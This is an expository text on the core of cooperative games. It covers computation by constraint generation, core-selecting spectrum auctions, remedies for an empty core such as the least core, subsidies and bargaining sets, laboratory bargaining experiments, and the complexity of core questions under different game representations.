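Step 2 often has many solutions, so the program needs a rule for choosing one. Suppose it gives firm 1 as much as possible and then firm 2 as much as possible. Starting from a list of just the single firms, the warehouse game takes three rounds:

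| Round | Pairs on the list | Allocation found | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (120, 0, 0) | 60, for firms 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | (60, 60, 0) | 10, for firms 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3, 1 and 3 | (60, 50, 10) | None |

The result is a corner of the triangle. Firms 1 and 2 were never added to the list because the allocations in all three rounds happened to give them at least 80.

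The last search is still necessary. The allocation (0, 50, 70) also satisfies everything on the final list, but it gives firms 1 and 2 a total of only 50, and together they could make 80. A program that maximized firm 2's payoff and then firm 3's would have picked this allocation from that list. In the notation of the first section, step 2 finds a member of C(A, F′), where F′ is the short list. Only a search through all the coalitions can establish that this member is in the core.

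Proving that the core is empty doesn't require checking every coalition. With n agents, a minimal balanced collection has at most n members, so a list of at most n coalitions is always enough to show that no allocation is stable.

Constraint generation therefore shortens the linear programme but does not remove the search. If the worths come as an unstructured table, each search may have to go through all 2ⁿ − 2 entries. The method is useful when the worths come from a problem that a computer can optimise directly, without listing the coalitions. The difficulty of this optimisation depends on how the game is written down, which a later section covers.

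### Pricing an auction

This method is used in some combinatorial auctions, where bidders can bid for packages of items as well as single ones. A core-selecting auction sets prices so that no group of bidders and the seller could all do better with a different deal. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, list nine countries that have sold radio spectrum this way, including Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United Kingdom. The sales raised many billions of dollars.

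In a small example, a seller offers three items, a, b and c. Bidders 1, 2 and 3 each win one item with a bid of 20. The losing bids include 28 for a and b, 26 for a and c, 23 for b and c, 41 for all three, and 10 for each single item. A standard pricing rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. Here that is 10 each, so the seller gets 30. But the seller and the losing bidder who offered 41 for all three items would both prefer a sale at, say, 35.

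Constraint generation can start from the VCG prices and raise them only as far as it has to:

- At (10, 10, 10), the largest shortfall is 11, from the bid of 41. The program adds the condition that the three winners pay at least 41 in total. The closest prices that satisfy it are 13⅔ each.
- Winners 1 and 2 now pay 27⅓ for a and b, but another bidder offered 28. The program adds the condition that these two pay at least 28. The closest prices are now (14, 14, 13).
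- A further search finds no group with a shortfall, so these prices are final.

Prasad and colleagues report the same prices for a rule that governments have used in spectrum auctions, which keeps prices as close as possible to VCG prices. The programme did not need to include the bids of 26 and 23.

To search for a blocking coalition, the program runs the auction again with each winner's bid lowered by that winner's profit at the current prices, and finds the most valuable way to assign the items. If the total is higher than the seller's revenue, the bidders who would win this second auction can form such a coalition with the seller. For example, when each winner pays 13⅔, the bid of 28 and winner 3's lowered bid of 13⅔ total 41⅔, which is more than the seller's revenue of 41. Assigning the items is hard in general, but Prasad and colleagues describe it as routine for modern solvers.

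*Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2023) notes that writing out all the conditions in advance would mean solving that assignment problem exponentially many times. In practice, a handful of conditions is usually enough, according to *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017). Prasad and colleagues studied a related pricing problem, which has one condition for every possible assignment of the items. With 128 items and 500 bids, their faster method typically needed about 60 rounds and 47 seconds. These results don't guarantee a short run in the worst case, but they show why auctioneers can work with core prices even though they cannot list every coalition.

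### When agents cannot pay each other

If utility is non-transferable, the analyst tests an allocation by searching each coalition's set V(S) for a payoff vector that all its members strictly prefer, instead of just comparing two numbers. Finding a core allocation is also no longer a linear programme, but Herbert Scarf proved a counterpart to the Bondareva-Shapley theorem in 1967.

By Scarf's theorem, every balanced game has a non-empty core, but "balanced" now has a different definition. Iehlé (2004), in *Transfer rate rules and core selections in NTU games*, uses a version of this theorem. A game is balanced if, for any balanced collection of coalitions and any payoff vector x, the grand coalition can deliver all of x whenever each coalition in the collection could give its own members what they get in x. The theorem also needs three technical conditions: each V(S) includes its boundary,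 agents can always accept less, and what a coalition can provide is limited once each member gets at least what it could secure alone.

Without transferable utility, coalitions have no worths to add up, so the weights only determine which collections are balanced. When utility is transferable, the two definitions of a balanced game agree. Suppose x(S) ≤ v(S) for every coalition S in a balanced collection. Multiplying each inequality by its weight λ_S and adding gives x(N) ≤ Σ λ_S v(S). If Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N), then x(N) ≤ v(N), so the grand coalition can achieve x.

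The game with a driver who has one free seat is balanced. Agent 2 can give a lift to agent 1 or agent 3, and both the driver and the passenger get 1. The payoff vector (1, 1, 1) is possible for the pair 1 and 2 and for the pair 2 and 3, but not for the grand coalition. This does not violate the balancedness condition, because those two pairs are not a balanced collection. Agents 1 and 3 appear in one pair each, so both pairs would need a weight of 1, which would give agent 2 a total of 2 instead of 1. Adding the pair 1 and 3 makes the collection balanced, but that pair can achieve nothing, so (1, 1, 1) is not possible for every coalition in it. The remaining collections also satisfy the condition, and the core is non-empty, as the first section found. Scarf's theorem does not extend to the strict core, which is empty in this game.

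Ray notes that without transfers, balancedness is sufficient for a non-empty core but not necessary, so the converse of Scarf's theorem is false. Suppose three friends have one tandem bicycle. Any two can ride it and get 1 each, and the third gets 0. The three pairs form a balanced collection, and each pair can give its members their part of (1, 1, 1), but the three friends together cannot achieve (1, 1, 1), so the game is not balanced. Its core is still non-empty, because if friends 1 and 2 ride, neither would gain by switching to friend 3. If the friends could pay each other, the core would be empty, because every pair and the whole group would be worth 2, while weights of ½ on the pairs would give 3.

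Scarf's proof also gives a procedure for computing a core allocation. When each V(S) comes from a finite list of payoff vectors, the procedure replaces one vector at a time until it reaches an allocation that no coalition blocks.

Researchers later found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which Iehlé describes as dependent balancedness. The weights can change with the payoffs under consideration, and a game has a non-empty core exactly when some suitable rule for varying them exists. This condition is less practical than the Bondareva-Shapley theorem because the analyst has to find such a rule and has no finite list of inequalities to check.

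## When no allocation is stable

The core is a demanding test because a single coalition can rule out an allocation. If two agents in a hundred could each gain a penny by leaving together, the allocation is outside the core, however well it suits the other ninety-eight. In some games, every allocation gives some coalition a reason to leave, so the core is empty.

The warehouse firms could easily end up in this position. Suppose the only building large enough for all three costs more than they expected, so their joint saving falls from 120 to 100. The pairs can still save 80, 70 and 60. The balanced weights in the previous section imply that a stable division needs a total of at least 105. The firms have only 100, so the core is empty.

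The three firms still save the most by working together. Together they save 20 more than firms 1 and 2 would save without firm 3, and the game is still superadditive, but no division of the savings is stable.

Majority voting is the classic case in which no allocation is stable. Three agents have a prize worth 1 to divide, and any two of them can decide who gets it. Under any division, at least one agent has a positive share, and the other two can take that share and split it. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, give the general rule for games in which each coalition wins either 1 or nothing and extra members never turn a win into a loss. The core is empty unless some agent has a veto, meaning that no coalition can win without it. If there are veto holders, the core consists of every division that gives them the whole prize. If agent 1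 has a veto in the three-agent vote, the only stable division is (1, 0, 0), even though agent 1 still needs a partner to win.

### Exit costs and subsidies

One response to an empty core is to ignore small gains. As Airiau notes, building a new coalition has costs of its own, so it may not be worth leaving for very little. Suppose every coalition will put up with a shortfall of ε. An allocation x of v(N) then passes if

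x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N.

The least core is the set of allocations that pass at the smallest ε for which any allocation passes. Finding it takes another linear programme, which minimises ε.

For the three firms, adding the conditions for the pairs gives 2 × 100 ≥ 210 − 3ε, so ε is at least 3⅓. At that value each pair gets exactly 3⅓ less than it could make alone, which leaves only one possible allocation, (43⅓, 33⅓, 23⅓). A variant that charges each departing member instead of the coalition as a whole needs a charge of 1⅔ per firm and gives the same allocation, because only the pairs matter here. In games where coalitions of different sizes want to leave, the two versions can give different allocations.

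The least core can contain many allocations in larger games. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) surveys the nucleolus, which selects one of them. It makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on until only one allocation is left. The nucleolus always exists, and it lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty. The firms can find theirs by starting from an equal split of 33⅓ each. Firms 1 and 2 are then 13⅓ short, firms 1 and 3 are 3⅓ short, and firms 2 and 3 have 6⅔ more than they could make alone. Moving 10 from firm 3 to firm 1 leaves every pair 3⅓ short. Any further transfer that helps one pair makes another worse off.

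An allocation in the least core is stable only if leaving costs a group of firms at least as much as they would gain by it. Lawyers' fees or a penalty clause in the contract might make leaving expensive enough. Nobody pays the penalty as long as the coalition holds, but the firms have to sign the contract first, and somebody has to be able to enforce it.

Bachrach and colleagues instead consider a payment from outside. A city council that wants fewer lorries on its roads might offer the firms a subsidy if all three share the warehouse. The cost of stability is the smallest subsidy that makes the core non-empty. Here it is 105 − 100 = 5, and the firms can then divide 105 as (45, 35, 25), which leaves no pair short. Each firm gets 1⅔ more than in the least core, so each pair gets 3⅓ more, which is the amount it was short.

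The subsidies can be large. In the three-agent majority vote, the cost of stability is ½, half the value of the prize. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in a superadditive game with n agents it is at most (√n − 1)v(N), and that for large n some games come close to this limit. For a hundred agents, the limit is nine times what they produce together. Without superadditivity, the subsidy can be even larger. If every coalition is worth 1, including a single agent, each agent has to get 1 to stay, and the subsidy is n − 1.

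The council also has to see who is cooperating, so that it can withhold the money if a firm leaves. The subsidy doesn't change what the pairs can do, so the council has to keep paying for as long as it wants the arrangement to last.

### Splitting into several coalitions

Sometimes no allocation is stable because the agents should not all be in one coalition. A coalition structure partitions the agents into separate coalitions, each of which divides its worth among its members. The outcome is stable if x(S) ≥ v(S) for every possible coalition S, including those that would take members from several existing coalitions.

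Suppose four agents have plenty of identical tasks. Each task takes two agents and is worth 1, but a coalition can do only one task at a time. The grand coalition is therefore worth 1, the same as a pair. Its core is empty because agents 1 and 2 could make 1 on their own, as could agents 3 and 4, and the grand coalition has only 1 to divide among all four. If they split into those two pairs and each agent takes ½, the outcome is stable. Any other pair would also make 1, which its members already have between them, and a group of three would make only 1 when its members already have 1½.

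Splitting up cannot give the warehouse firms a stable allocation, because stable payments must total at least 105 and no partition of the firms produces more than 100. Splitting up also fails in any other superadditive game with an empty core, since no partition is worth more than the grand coalition. A subsidy could hold a smaller coalition together, but it would have to be larger than the subsidy for the grand coalition. If firms 1 and 2 share a warehouse and firm 3 stays out, the total saving is 80, so the subsidy must be 25. All of it goes to firm 3, which would otherwise tempt one of the others away.

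Coalition structures therefore help when agents get in each other's way or can do more in several teams than in one, but not when the agents would produce the most together and cannot agree on how to share it.

### Objections that would not last

The remedies so far are based on the assumption that a coalition will leave if it has something to gain. But the coalition that leaves may be no more stable than the one it broke up, and its members might do better to consider that before leaving.

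Suppose the firms have agreed on (43⅓, 33⅓, 23⅓). Firm 1 proposes to leave with firm 2 and split their 80 into 45 for itself and 35 for firm 2, so both would gain. Firm 3 can then offer firm 2 the same 35 and keep 25 of the 60 they would make together, which is more than its original 23⅓. If firm 2 accepts, firm 1 ends up with nothing.

Robert Aumann, Morton Davis and Michael Maschler turned this exchange into a solution in the early 1960s. Iñarra and colleagues define it in three steps:

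- An objection of agent i against agent j is a coalition S that contains i but not j, with a division of v(S) that gives i more than before and no other member less.
- A counterobjection is a coalition T that contains j but not i. It must give any members it shares with S at least what the objection offered them, and its other members at least what they had before.
- The bargaining set contains the allocations at which every objection has a counterobjection, and no agent gets less than it could make alone.

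An equal split of the 100 fails this test. Firm 1 can object against firm 3 by offering firm 2 half of the 80 that the two of them can make. To counter, firm 3 would have to match that 40 and keep its own 33⅓, but firms 2 and 3 can make only 60. The only allocation in the bargaining set is (43⅓, 33⅓, 23⅓). In any other allocation, the pairs' shortfalls are unequal, and a member of the pair with the largest shortfall has an objection that the third firm cannot match.

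The bargaining set always contains the nucleolus, so it is never empty. It also contains the whole core, because a core allocation faces no objections. However, as Iñarra and colleagues acknowledge, it may include a great many allocations, some of them undesirable. The definition also considers only two moves, without giving a reason to stop there. After firm 3 has offered firm 2 its 35, firm 1 can still respond with 40. *The quasi-prekernel for cooperative games* (Kong, Peters and Sun, 2026) defines another version, in which the objections and counterobjections do not depend on particular agents.

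Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets are another option when the core is empty. In the majority vote, one stable set consists of (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Agents 2 and 3 can object to (½, ½, 0) by splitting the prize 0.6 to 0.4. Agent 1 can then offer agent 3 an equal split, leaving agent 2 with nothing instead of the half it had before objecting. The set describes a convention that two agents will share equally, without specifying which two. But Grabisch and Sudhölter list serious drawbacks: a game can have infinitely many stable sets or none, and no algorithm is known for finding them.

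Farsighted agents consider where a sequence of departures would end. Suppose three partners in a business hold 4, 3 and 2 votes. A majority of the votes can expel a partner without compensation, after which the remaining partners can vote again. Any two partners could expel the third and share the business, but the one with more votes would then have a majority alone and could expel the other. The partner with fewer votes in each possible pair therefore refuses to form it, and all three stay. The partnership would be unstable under a test that considered only the first expulsion.

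That conclusion depends on knowing that the remaining partners could vote again and that an expelled partner could not return. A characteristic function contains neither fact. The partners also have to work out the later moves correctly and trust one another to do the same. If the partner with 2 votes overlooks the second vote, the partnership can still break up.

### When the core leaves too much open

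A core can also be so large that it does little to narrow the choice of allocation, as in the first section's game, where no pair could make anything without the third agent.

Markets in which agents pair off often have large cores too. *Decentralized Matching with Transfers* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports laboratory experiments on such markets. In one small example, A and B are on one side and C and D on the other. A and C can divide 6 between them, A and D can divide 5, B and C can divide 2, and B and D can divide 4. The best arrangement pairs A with C and B with D, for a total of 10. If a is A's share of the 6 and b is B's share of the 4, no pair has a reason to break away as long as a − b is between 1 and 4. B's share can therefore be anything from 0 to 4.

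Stability doesn't help the agents choose among these outcomes. Splitting each pair's money equally is just inside the core, since A and D would get 3 + 2 = 5, exactly what they could make together. According to the standard theory, whether the equal split is in the core should not affect who pairs with whom, but researchers found that it did. They also found that, in markets with equal numbers on the two sides, none of the existing rules for selecting part of the core could explain what individuals earned.

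The nucleolus is one such rule. In the original warehouse game, where the three firms save 120, the nucleolus is (50, 40, 30), which gives every pair 10 more than it could save on its own. The Shapley value is (45, 40, 35). Both allocations are in the core, so choosing between them requires another argument, such as one about fairness or about which coalition is most likely to leave.

### What groups do in the laboratory

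In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) studied how often people reach a core allocation when one exists. They had 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo bargain in groups of three, with five minutes to agree on how to divide 120 points. If only two of them made a deal, they divided what that pair was worth, which was usually less. Anyone could make an offer at any time, and a deal took effect once every member of the proposed coalition had accepted it. Each student played ten games with different values for the pairs. Five of the games had an empty core, so half of the 1,200 group outcomes came from games with a core.

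All three players reached an agreement in 285 of the 600 groups with a non-empty core and in 82 of the 600 with an empty core. Of the 285 agreements, 185 (65%) were in the core. That is only 31% of the 600 groups that could have reached a core allocation, because most of the other groups left one player out.

Whether the core was empty mattered less than how large it was. In each of the six games below, three players could divide 120 points, and 120 groups played each game. The second column gives the lowest total at which no pair would have a reason to leave.

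| Worth of the pairs | Total needed for stability | Three-way agreements | Agreements in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 70 | 130 | 26 | None possible |
| 100, 90, 50 | 120 | 31 | 1 |
| 100, 90, 30 | 110 | 31 | 6 |
| 90, 70, 50 | 105 | 63 | 37 |
| 90, 70, 30 | 95 | 51 | 32 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 75 | 109 | 109 |

The core was empty in the first game and contained a single allocation, (70, 30, 20), in the second, but the number of three-way agreements hardly changed. Only one group found that allocation. The other four games with an empty core are harder to interpret because the strongest pair was worth 120 by itself, so including the third player added nothing. Shinoda and Funaki point out that this alone might have discouraged three-way agreements.

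Leng's *An Experimental Implementation of the Core* reports an experiment with about 630 students at Nanjing Audit University. Three players could divide 150 points if they all agreed, and no pair could divide more than 140. In two of the games, the core was a single allocation. Raising every pair's worth by 10 points made the core empty, and the share of groups in which all three players agreed fell from 43% to 14% in one game and from 25% to 7% in the other. This suggests that having a core can matter even when it contains only one allocation. In the first of these games, that allocation was (70, 60, 20), and the three-way agreements averaged about (66, 61, 24).

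About 90% of groups reached a three-way agreement in the two games where Leng's core was largest. But the equal split was in the core in those games, and it was also the offer players accepted most often. The same is true of the last game in the table, where 69 of the 109 agreements were equal splits. These high rates are weak evidence that people look for stable allocations, because they may just like equal shares, which happen to be stable when two-player coalitions are worth little.

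When the core is empty, people tend to form pairs and split equally. In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025) gave groups of three a choice between 300 points to share among everyone and 260 to share between any two of them. They ran 12 sets of nine players for 20 rounds each, with new groups every round. More than 86% of the 720 outcomes were pairs, and the proportion rose as the players gained experience. In half of the sets, every player received an extra 100 points whatever happened. In theory this changes nothing, because it raises every coalition's worth by 100 per member, but the proportion of pairs was 95% with the extra points and 78% without them. Funaki and colleagues suggest that the players felt less guilty about leaving someone out when that person would still get something. Tremewan and Vanberg found a similar pattern with majority votes. In *The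 dynamics of coalition formation*, they let groups of three bargain over a series of payments that any two could approve, and one player got nothing in two thirds of the payments.

People can miss stable outcomes even with a procedure to help them. *Clearinghouses for two-sided matching* (Echenique, Wilson and Yariv, 2016) tested the method that matches new doctors to hospitals in the United States. The method produces a stable matching if participants act on their true preferences, and in a one-to-one market the stable matchings are the core. Only 48% of the outcomes in the experiment were stable.

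The core can also be too extreme a prediction. In a market with two buyers and three sellers, each with one unit to trade, the core gives the sellers nothing because they compete with one another. *An experiment on a core controversy* (Yan, Friedman and Munro, 2016) tested a market of this kind, in which one extra seller is enough for the core to give buyers the entire surplus. Sellers could in principle avoid this by colluding, but successful collusion was fairly rare and became rarer over time. Leng found in a related experiment, *An Experimental Implementation of Cooperative Games*, that buyers claimed significantly more than sellers, as in the core, but that sellers still kept part of the surplus, although one seller was usually left out and got nothing.

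Some of the agreements at Waseda were unstable because players overlooked a coalition. Of the three players, A was the strongest, B the second strongest and C the weakest. A and B made 520 deals without C, and in 27 of them, all the members of some other coalition would have done better by forming it and splitting its value equally. In 24 of those 27, the only such coalition was B and C, the pair with the least to divide. B gave A too much for fear of losing A to a better offer from C, when B could have turned to C instead.

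## How the work grows with the number of agents

A computer that checks a billion coalitions per second would need about 13 days to check every possible coalition among fifty agents, and more than 37,000 years for seventy. Whether it can avoid checking them all depends on how the analyst represents the game.

A full table of worths is exponentially long in the number of agents, so even a method that reads every entry looks fast compared with the length of its input, as Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) point out in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*. Asking how the work grows becomes meaningful when the description is short, like a graph or a list of rules. The work may then grow only as a fixed power of the description's length, which computer scientists call polynomial time, or it may grow exponentially.

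### Three questions about the core

An analyst may want to know three things:

- membership: is this particular outcome in the core?
- non-emptiness: does the core contain any outcome?
- search: which outcome is in the core?

When utility is transferable, a fast membership test is enough to answer all three questions. If the test shows only that some coalition blocks, *Complexity of Stability-based Solution Concepts in Multi-issue and MC-net Cooperative Games* (Li and Conitzer, 2014) gives a way to find one. The method raises one agent's payoff so high that no coalition containing it could block, then runs the test again. If some coalition still blocks, the method leaves that agent out for good. Otherwise, it restores the agent's payoff and keeps the agent. After one run per agent, the agents kept form a blocking coalition. The ellipsoid method, a relative of constraint generation, needs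 only polynomially many such coalitions to find a core allocation or establish that none exists.

Bonzon and colleagues proved that the core of a Boolean game without costs is never empty, but testing whether a given outcome is in the core can still be hard.

A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. At the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one of the two answers has a short proof, but checking that proof is a question in NP or coNP. A question is complete for its class if it is as hard as any other in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any question that is complete for one of these classes.

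Core membership fits naturally in coNP, because a single blocking coalition proves that an outcome is not in the core. The obvious way to prove that an outcome is in the core is to list every comparison.

| Description of the game | Is this outcome in the core? | Is the core non-empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted graph, no negative weights | Polynomial time | Always |
| Weighted graph, any weights | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
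| Weighted voting | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| List of rules | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Qualitative coalitional game, with a formula for the choices | coNP-complete | At most second level |
| Cooperative Boolean game | coNP-complete | Complete for the second level |

### Graphs and negative cuts

In a graph game, a coalition's worth is the sum of the weights of the edges between its members. Deng and Papadimitriou picture the agents as cities that must divide the income from the highways connecting them. The Shapley value gives each city half the income from each of its highways.

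Write cut(S) for the total weight of the edges between a coalition S and everyone else. Under the half-and-half rule, S gets all the weight inside it and half the weight leaving it:

x(S) = v(S) + ½ cut(S).

So S blocks this allocation exactly when cut(S) is negative. In that case, no other allocation is stable either. The grand coalition's worth, v(N), is v(S) plus the worth of everyone else plus cut(S). When cut(S) is negative, the two sides' separate worths add up to more than v(N), so any division of v(N) gives at least one side less than it could make alone. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the graph has no negative cut.

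If no weight is negative, no cut is negative, and the half-and-half allocation is always in the core. With mixed weights, the analyst has to find out whether a negative cut exists. Deng and Papadimitriou prove that this is as hard as MAX-CUT, a well-known NP-complete problem. MAX-CUT starts from a graph with n nodes, non-negative weights and a target K, and asks whether the nodes can split into two groups with a total weight of more than K between them. Any such problem can be turned into a graph game:

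1. Make each node an agent and reverse the sign of every weight.
2. Let M be the total of the original weights. Add two agents, X and Y, and link each of them to every original agent with an edge of weight M.
3. Link X to Y with an edge of weight K − nM.

If X and Y are on the same side of a cut, at least one original agent is on the other side. Its edges to X and Y add 2M to the cut, while the negative edges can subtract at most M, so the cut is not negative. If X and Y are on opposite sides, every original agent is separated from exactly one of them, which adds nM. Including the edge between X and Y, the total is K minus the original weight across the cut. The total is therefore negative exactly when that original weight is more than K.

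For a triangle whose three edges have weight 1, with K = 1, M is 3, the edge between X and Y has weight 1 − 9 = −8, and the five agents together are worth −3 + 18 − 8 = 7. X and agent 1 can make 3, and Y can make 5 with agents 2 and 3. Their total of 8 exceeds 7, so the core is empty. This is as expected, because a triangle can be split with two edges across, which is more than K. If K is 2, the grand coalition is worth 8 and the core is non-empty, because no split of a triangle has more than two edges across. A fast test for an empty core would therefore solve MAX-CUT.

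Checking whether an allocation is in the core is also easy when no weight is negative. An allocation is in the core exactly when the weight of each edge can be divided between its two agents so that every agent gets its payoff. Such a division gives each coalition at least the total weight of the edges between its members. Suppose the edges 12, 13 and 23 have weights 6, 4 and 2. The allocation (9, 2, 1) is stable because agent 1 can take 5 from its edge with agent 2 and all 4 from its edge with agent 3, while agents 2 and 3 split the 2 on their edge equally. The allocation (11, 1, 0) is not stable, because agent 1's edges have a total weight of only 10. Finding the division is a maximum-flow problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. The same method works if the weights belong to larger groups instead of pairs, as long as none is negative.

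### Votes and rules

In a weighted voting game, each agent has a number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. As in the majority vote above, the core depends only on who has a veto, so the analyst only has to remove each agent in turn and check whether the rest still reach the quota. Suppose three partners have 4, 3 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 6. Without the first partner, the others have only 5, so that partner has a veto and the core is non-empty.

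Deng and Papadimitriou call the core trivial for majority voting, but they wrongly say that it is empty whenever there are two different minimal majorities. If three agents have 2, 1 and 1 votes, agent 1 can form a minimal majority with either of the others, but no majority can form without agent 1, so the core is not empty. They are still right that for majority voting the core is easy to compute and the Shapley value is very hard, while for graph games with mixed weights the Shapley value is easy and the core is hard.

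The lists of rules described earlier are called marginal contribution nets, or MC-nets. Ieong and Shoham introduced them in *Marginal Contribution Nets* and also allowed rules that apply only when certain agents are absent, which can make a description much shorter. For example, if every coalition is worth 1, a list of rules that only require agents to be present needs one rule for every coalition. If rules can also require absences, n rules are enough, where rule i adds 1 when agent i is present and all lower-numbered agents are absent.

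MC-nets inherit the hardness of graph games because each edge of a graph can become a rule. But Ieong and Shoham found that the difficulty depends on how the rules connect the agents. Their method uses a graph that links any two agents who appear in the same rule, and takes exponential time only in that graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree.

A chain of twenty agents, in which each rule involves only neighbours, shows why this helps. A program can go along the chain and compute two numbers at each agent: the largest shortfall among coalitions of the agents so far that include this agent, and the largest among those that leave it out. It computes each pair from the previous one, so it finds the largest shortfall among more than a million coalitions after computing about forty numbers.

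Superadditivity makes it trivial to decide whether a graph game's core is non-empty, because a superadditive graph game has no negative weights. But Li and Conitzer proved that the question stays hard for several kinds of MC-net even when the game is superadditive. In the proof for graph games, a coalition and its complement are enough to show that the core is empty. Superadditivity rules out that kind of proof, so Li and Conitzer's is more complicated and has to use overlapping coalitions with fractional weights.

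Ieong and Shoham could not determine whether non-emptiness for MC-nets is in coNP. The obvious proof that a core is empty is exponentially long because it gives a weight to every coalition. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, showed that the problem is in coNP by using the shorter proof described earlier, which lists at most n coalitions and their worths. A small linear programme then confirms that no division of v(N) gives each of these coalitions at least its worth. This works for any description from which a computer can calculate a coalition's worth in polynomial time, so a more expressive description of this kind does not move either question into a harder class.

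Greco and colleagues also show that a more lenient solution concept can be harder to check. Proving that an allocation is outside the bargaining set requires finding an objection and verifying that it has no counterobjection. Deciding membership in the bargaining set is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even for graph games, as Deng and Papadimitriou had conjectured.

### Goals and actions

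In Boolean games and qualitative coalitional games, checking whether an outcome is in the core can be hard even with one agent. Suppose the agent does nothing and its goal, a logical formula, is not achieved. It has an objection exactly when some combination of its actions makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A qualitative game is just as hard if a formula describes the available choices, because the agent then has to find a choice that fits the formula and includes a goal it wants. In both games, a coalition and its plan are a short proof that an outcome is not in the core, so core membership is in coNP, and the hardness of the one-agent case makes it coNP-complete.

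Deciding whether the core is non-empty is harder for Boolean games than for games with transferable utility. Without transfers, a list of n coalitions cannot in general prove that the core is empty. A stable outcome proves that the core is non-empty, but checking that the outcome is stable is a coNP problem.

A version of matching pennies shows that this extra difficulty is real. Suppose that actions are free, that outsiders keep their actions unchanged and that two agents have opposite goals. An outcome is then in the core exactly when the winner's actions would win whatever the loser did. Take any formula whose variables are divided between the agents, and give each agent a coin. Agent 1 wins if the formula is true or the coins match. Agent 2 can never be sure of winning, since agent 1 could match its coin. Agent 2 could also avoid a match, so agent 1 is sure of winning exactly when it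 can set its variables to make the formula true whatever agent 2 does. Deciding whether this core is non-empty therefore means deciding whether agent 1 has such a setting, which is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### Sampling coalitions

These results apply to finding an exact answer in the worst case. An analyst who will accept an allocation that most coalitions would not block can consider only a random sample of coalitions.

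Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, proposed this for cases where information is the obstacle. A department head who wants to divide bonuses stably would need to know what every subset of the staff could have produced alone. At best, she knows this for some groups. Let D be a probability distribution over coalitions. An allocation x is probably stable, with error p, if

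Pr(x(S) ≥ v(S)) ≥ 1 − p, for a coalition S drawn from D.

The method samples coalitions from D and solves the usual linear programme for only those coalitions. If the core is non-empty, the payments total at most v(N), since leaving out conditions cannot raise the programme's minimum. The result is "probably approximately" stable because up to a share p of coalitions may still block, and there is a small chance, q, that the sample was so unrepresentative that more than p of them do.

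If 1% of coalitions would block some fixed allocation, 1,000 draws miss all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts. But the programme chooses its allocation after the draws, to suit exactly those coalitions, so it needs a larger sample. How much larger depends on n. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) explains why: for any n + 1 coalitions, there is some pattern of satisfied and unsatisfied coalitions that no allocation can produce. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, prove that when the core is non-empty, a sample proportional to

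(n + log(1/q)) / p

is enough. For a hundred agents and an error of 1%, that is on the order of ten thousand coalitions out of about 10³⁰. The analyst can also check the result afterwards. If 300 new draws contain no blocking coalition, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of coalitions block.

*If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) extends the method to games with an empty core by aiming for the least core. Its sample-size formula has p² in place of p. The paper also proves that no similar shortcut exists for the nucleolus, which can require exponentially many samples.

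The linear programme still grows with the sample. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a series of small corrections. When a coalition's payoffs fall short of its value, its members split a raise that covers the shortfall, and then every agent gives up an equal amount to bring the total back to v(N). In the warehouse example, the allocation (70, 40, 10) leaves firms 2 and 3 short by 10. One correction gives (66⅔, 41⅔, 11⅔) and reduces their shortfall to 6⅔. Each further correction removes another third of the shortfall, and the payoffs approach (60, 45, 15), which is in the core. Progress is slower when coalitions are sampled at random. The guaranteed bound on the shortfall is then inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the shortfall can take sixteen times as many steps.

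The newest work combines sampling with constraint generation. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) divides credit among the web pages an AI model used to answer a question. A set of pages is worth 1 if the model can answer correctly from those pages alone, and checking this takes two calls to the model. The method draws a new sample for each proposed allocation and adds the blocking coalitions it finds as constraints. In theory, the total sample is proportional to n²/p, ignoring logarithms, compared with n/p² for Yan and Procaccia, so it is smaller when p is below 1/n. In tests with 32 pages per question, the method typically matched the older method's results with about 2,200 calls instead of 8,192. When a language model suggested which coalitions to check, the method typically needed only 64 to 145 calls, but its allocations usually left coalitions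 somewhat worse off.

Sampling also works in some games without transfers. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) covers games in which agents care only about who is in their group. In these games, a sample is enough if a program can efficiently find a partition that none of the sampled coalitions would block.

### Blocking coalitions that a sample misses

Some agents may have reason to abandon a probably stable allocation immediately. Suppose a hundred agents are worth 100 together. Agents 1 and 2 can make 10 by themselves, any larger group containing both, short of the full hundred, can also make 10, and all other coalitions are worth nothing. An equal split gives everyone 1, so agents 1 and 2 could leave and earn 5 each. Only coalitions containing both of them and at most seven others block the split. If every coalition is equally likely to be drawn, a typical one has about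 fifty members, and the chance of drawing one that blocks is about 1 in 10²⁰.

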